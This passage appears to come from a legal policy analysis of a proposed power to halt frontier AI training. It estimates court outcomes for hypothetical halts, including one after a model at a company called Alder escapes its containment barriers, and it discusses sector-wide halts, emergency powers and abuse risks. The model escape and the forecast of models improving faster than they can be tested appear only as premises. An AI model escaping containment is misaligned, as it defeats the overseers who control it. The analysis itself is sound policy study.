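The order would probably survive. The Secretary needs only a reasonable belief at this stage, and the model already got past one set of barriers that Alder trusted. Only a few weeks later, a judge would hesitate to assume that the next set will hold. The government's chances are perhaps four in five, provided its experts can explain how the skills the model used could lead to mass harm. This estimate and those below are rough judgments, since no court has ruled on a training halt.

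Alder's position improves at day 45, when the Secretary must make the full finding to renew the order. By then Alder will have had six weeks to rebuild its barriers and invite outsiders to attack them. If the new barriers hold up and the Secretary merely repeats the first finding, Alder should win.

Adding a containment rule to the statute would change this case most. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, wanted such language after a July incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the statute required developers to train covered models on isolated machines, and let the Secretary halt any run that broke the rule, the parties would argue about how Alder had set up its network. The government could prove that far more easily than a forecast. Congress could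 instead delete the words about narrower measures. That would also make renewal easier, but a developer would then have no good argument against a halt that went further than the danger required.

### A 90-day halt for everyone

In the second dispute, a model at a company called Birch reaches the published danger score for doing AI research without human help. Government analysts forecast that every model trained with more than 10^26 operations will reach that score within four months, and that some will then improve faster than anyone can test them. The Secretary orders every developer above the compute threshold to stop training for 90 days. The halt would idle about $650 million worth of computing at a company with 100,000 chips.

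If several developers sued, they would certainly argue that Congress may not let one official stop an industry, and some justices would agree. But that claim should fail under the current nondelegation test, because subsection (e) tightly limits when the Secretary may act. The major questions doctrine would not help the developers much either, since subsection (c) plainly grants a sector-wide power.

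Their strongest challenge is that the order does not satisfy subsection (e). The Secretary has to identify a practice that creates the risk and is common to the class, but in this order the Secretary identified only a size. Suppose Birch let its model design its own training tasks with almost no supervision, while a competitor, Cedar, is training an equally large model on tasks that its engineers write and check. Birch's test result provides little evidence about Cedar's model, and a forecast based mainly on size does not supply what is missing.

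The government would reply that very large training runs are themselves a practice, and that courts should defer to scientific predictions. Every covered model involves a very large run, so the first argument would make the requirement to identify a practice redundant, and judges usually avoid such readings. Deference would help the government more, but the analysts predicted a test score, and the Secretary would still have to explain how a model with that score could cause deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

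The developers have a slightly better case, with perhaps a three in five chance of winning. A lot would depend on the forecasters' record. If the department had published its method and correctly predicted the scores of the last few models, a judge would be more inclined to trust its forecasts for the next models.

Even if the developers won, most of the 90 days could pass before training restarted. They could not raise this argument until day 14, and the judge could take until day 44 to rule. She might then leave the order in force while the Secretary wrote a better one, or the government might obtain a stay of her ruling while it appealed. A judge could suspend the order earlier, but might be reluctant if the evidence about Birch was alarming.

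The Secretary could have avoided the problem by limiting the order to developers whose models design most of their own training. A court would probably uphold that version, and Cedar could continue training. If Congress wanted the broader halt to succeed, it could replace the words about a common practice with "evidence that models above the threshold create the risk". That would give the government the stronger case, but it would also strengthen the nondelegation objection, because the Secretary could stop a whole industry on a general theory about large models. Congress would do better to adopt its own finding that training above a certain size is dangerous, because a court would defer to that more readily.

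### A President uses another law

The third dispute concerns Dogwood, a company whose founder paid for advertisements against the President. The President declares a national emergency over foreign influence on AI. Citing IEEPA, the emergency powers law used to impose the 2025 tariffs, he orders Dogwood to stop training its next model because a foreign investment fund owns 8 percent of the company. He never asks the Secretary for a finding.

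Dogwood would rely mainly on subsection (j), the exclusivity clause. The President would answer that the clause covers only halts ordered because a model may be dangerous, while his reason is foreign ownership. That answer would fail if his order described what foreigners might do with the model, because that is a danger from the model. If he mentioned only ownership, Dogwood would turn to IEEPA itself. The act does not mention training, and a small foreign stake in a company does not obviously give foreigners an interest in everything the company does.

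Dogwood has about a nine in ten chance of winning. Either argument would be enough, and a court could decide both by reading statutes, without judging a forecast. The founder's advertisements would also support a retaliation claim under the First Amendment, but Dogwood would have to prove why the President acted, which is harder and slower. Subsection (i) would not help, because it limits only orders issued under the model section, which the President has not used. A sponsor could close that gap by changing "No order" to "No order to stop training, under this or any other law,".

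A second halt statute could change the result. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act after this section, the President could have the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown at Dogwood and argue that Congress plainly meant the newer power to operate independently of this section. Dogwood could reply that shutting down a model does not include stopping its training, but its chances of winning would fall to about even. The sponsors could prevent the conflict by adding one sentence to the later bill, providing that it does not authorize any order to stop training.

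### Will the text go out of date?

Parts of the model section will become outdated. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects that technical criteria that suit today's AI models will soon have the wrong numbers and perhaps not apply at all. He thinks the AI model itself may stop being the right thing to regulate, because so much can depend on how customers later adapt and use it. King likes the FRONTIER Act because it leaves most technical judgments to licensed outside verifiers. But he would let the department lower the compute threshold as well as raise it, and would also cover any model that scored high enough on official benchmarks.

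The illustrative section follows King's advice on the threshold but omits his benchmark test, so it would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. A drafter who worries more about small models than about uncertainty for small companies should add that test to subsection (a).

The word "training" could become a bigger problem over time than the numbers. If models learned continuously from their users, every conversation might change the weights, and an order to stop training would mean switching off the product. If progress came instead from giving finished models better tools, longer memories or more copies to work with, no weights would change and the section would not apply. Congress could try to cover both possibilities with "any activity that increases a model's capabilities", but buying faster chips might then count as training, and a developer would fairly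 call the clause vague.

Broader wording would not avoid the problem, because courts are wary when officials apply old, general words to a new technology. Congress would do better to keep the narrow word and revise it when the section comes up for renewal. King makes a similar point in favor of the FRONTIER Act. He thinks later legislation could replace the dated passages and leave the rest of the system in place. But AI can change a lot in five years, and Congress might need to act sooner.

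### Would a clear power be easier to abuse?

A halt statute would, in one respect, make it easier for a hostile administration to punish a developer. Without the statute, the developer's best defense is that no law authorizes the order, and subsection (b) removes that defense. A Secretary who disliked a company could wait for a minor escape, sign a firm order on a reasonable belief, and stop the company's training for two weeks before a judge could examine the evidence. Two weeks of idle time on 100,000 chips costs about $100 million. The company could bring a retaliation claim on the first day, but it would have little proof by then.

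A government without a clear power can still put pressure on developers. In the same month as the export directive to Anthropic, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, according to Tech Policy Press. A company that agrees to such a request has no order or written finding to challenge. *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (Whitford, 2026) quotes Rep. Lori Trahan describing existing federal governance as "ad hoc, opaque and blunt". Bullock expects security agencies to keep handling AI risks case by case, on doubtful legal authority, unless Congress passes new legislation.

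The illustrative section would make a short abusive halt easier to order and a long one much harder to sustain. Developers should probably accept that tradeoff, because a halt of several months could make a company lose its place in the market, while a two-week halt usually would not. The tradeoff is worse for a company that has little cash or is two weeks from finishing a model its investors are waiting for.

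Congress could protect developers further by requiring a judge's approval before any halt, much as Anthropic's leaked draft would for blocking a model's release or use. But strong protection against abuse can make it too hard for the government to act. Hashim argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today.

### Would the safeguards make the power too slow?

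The section's requirements would add very little delay to an order against a single developer. The Secretary needs a trigger, some evidence and a short written finding, and could have all three within a day. The report to Congress and the court case come afterward. A sector order would take longer, probably weeks, because the Secretary would have to learn how several companies train their models and estimate what a halt would cost them. In the meantime, orders against individual developers could stop the most worrying runs that had met a trigger.

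The trigger is a more serious problem, because subsection (d) would make the Secretary wait for a theft even if intelligence agencies learned that a foreign government was about to steal a model's weights. Adding "or is about to" would fix this, but it would also let the Secretary act on a prediction alone. A reasonable compromise would require specific evidence of a planned theft and let the developer go to court immediately instead of on day 14.

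Officials may lose more time finding out about a danger than meeting the legal requirements. The Secretary cannot use the FRONTIER Act's "meaningful emergency response authority," as the advocacy group Alliance for a Better Future called it in an endorsement published by Capitol Releases, against a danger nobody has reported. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an outside verifier that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Only "very large" developers have to hire such a verifier, meaning companies that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

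King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything and still not count as very large. He would require a verifier if a company met either test. The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues. An evaluator there might learn of an escape within the hour and could tell the Secretary which run to stop.

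Those evaluators would need technical expertise. Bullock argues that the government should start building it now, because it cannot do so in days or even months once a crisis begins. A department with few engineers would be slow under any statute, and findings it wrote in a hurry would be the easiest for a court to overturn.
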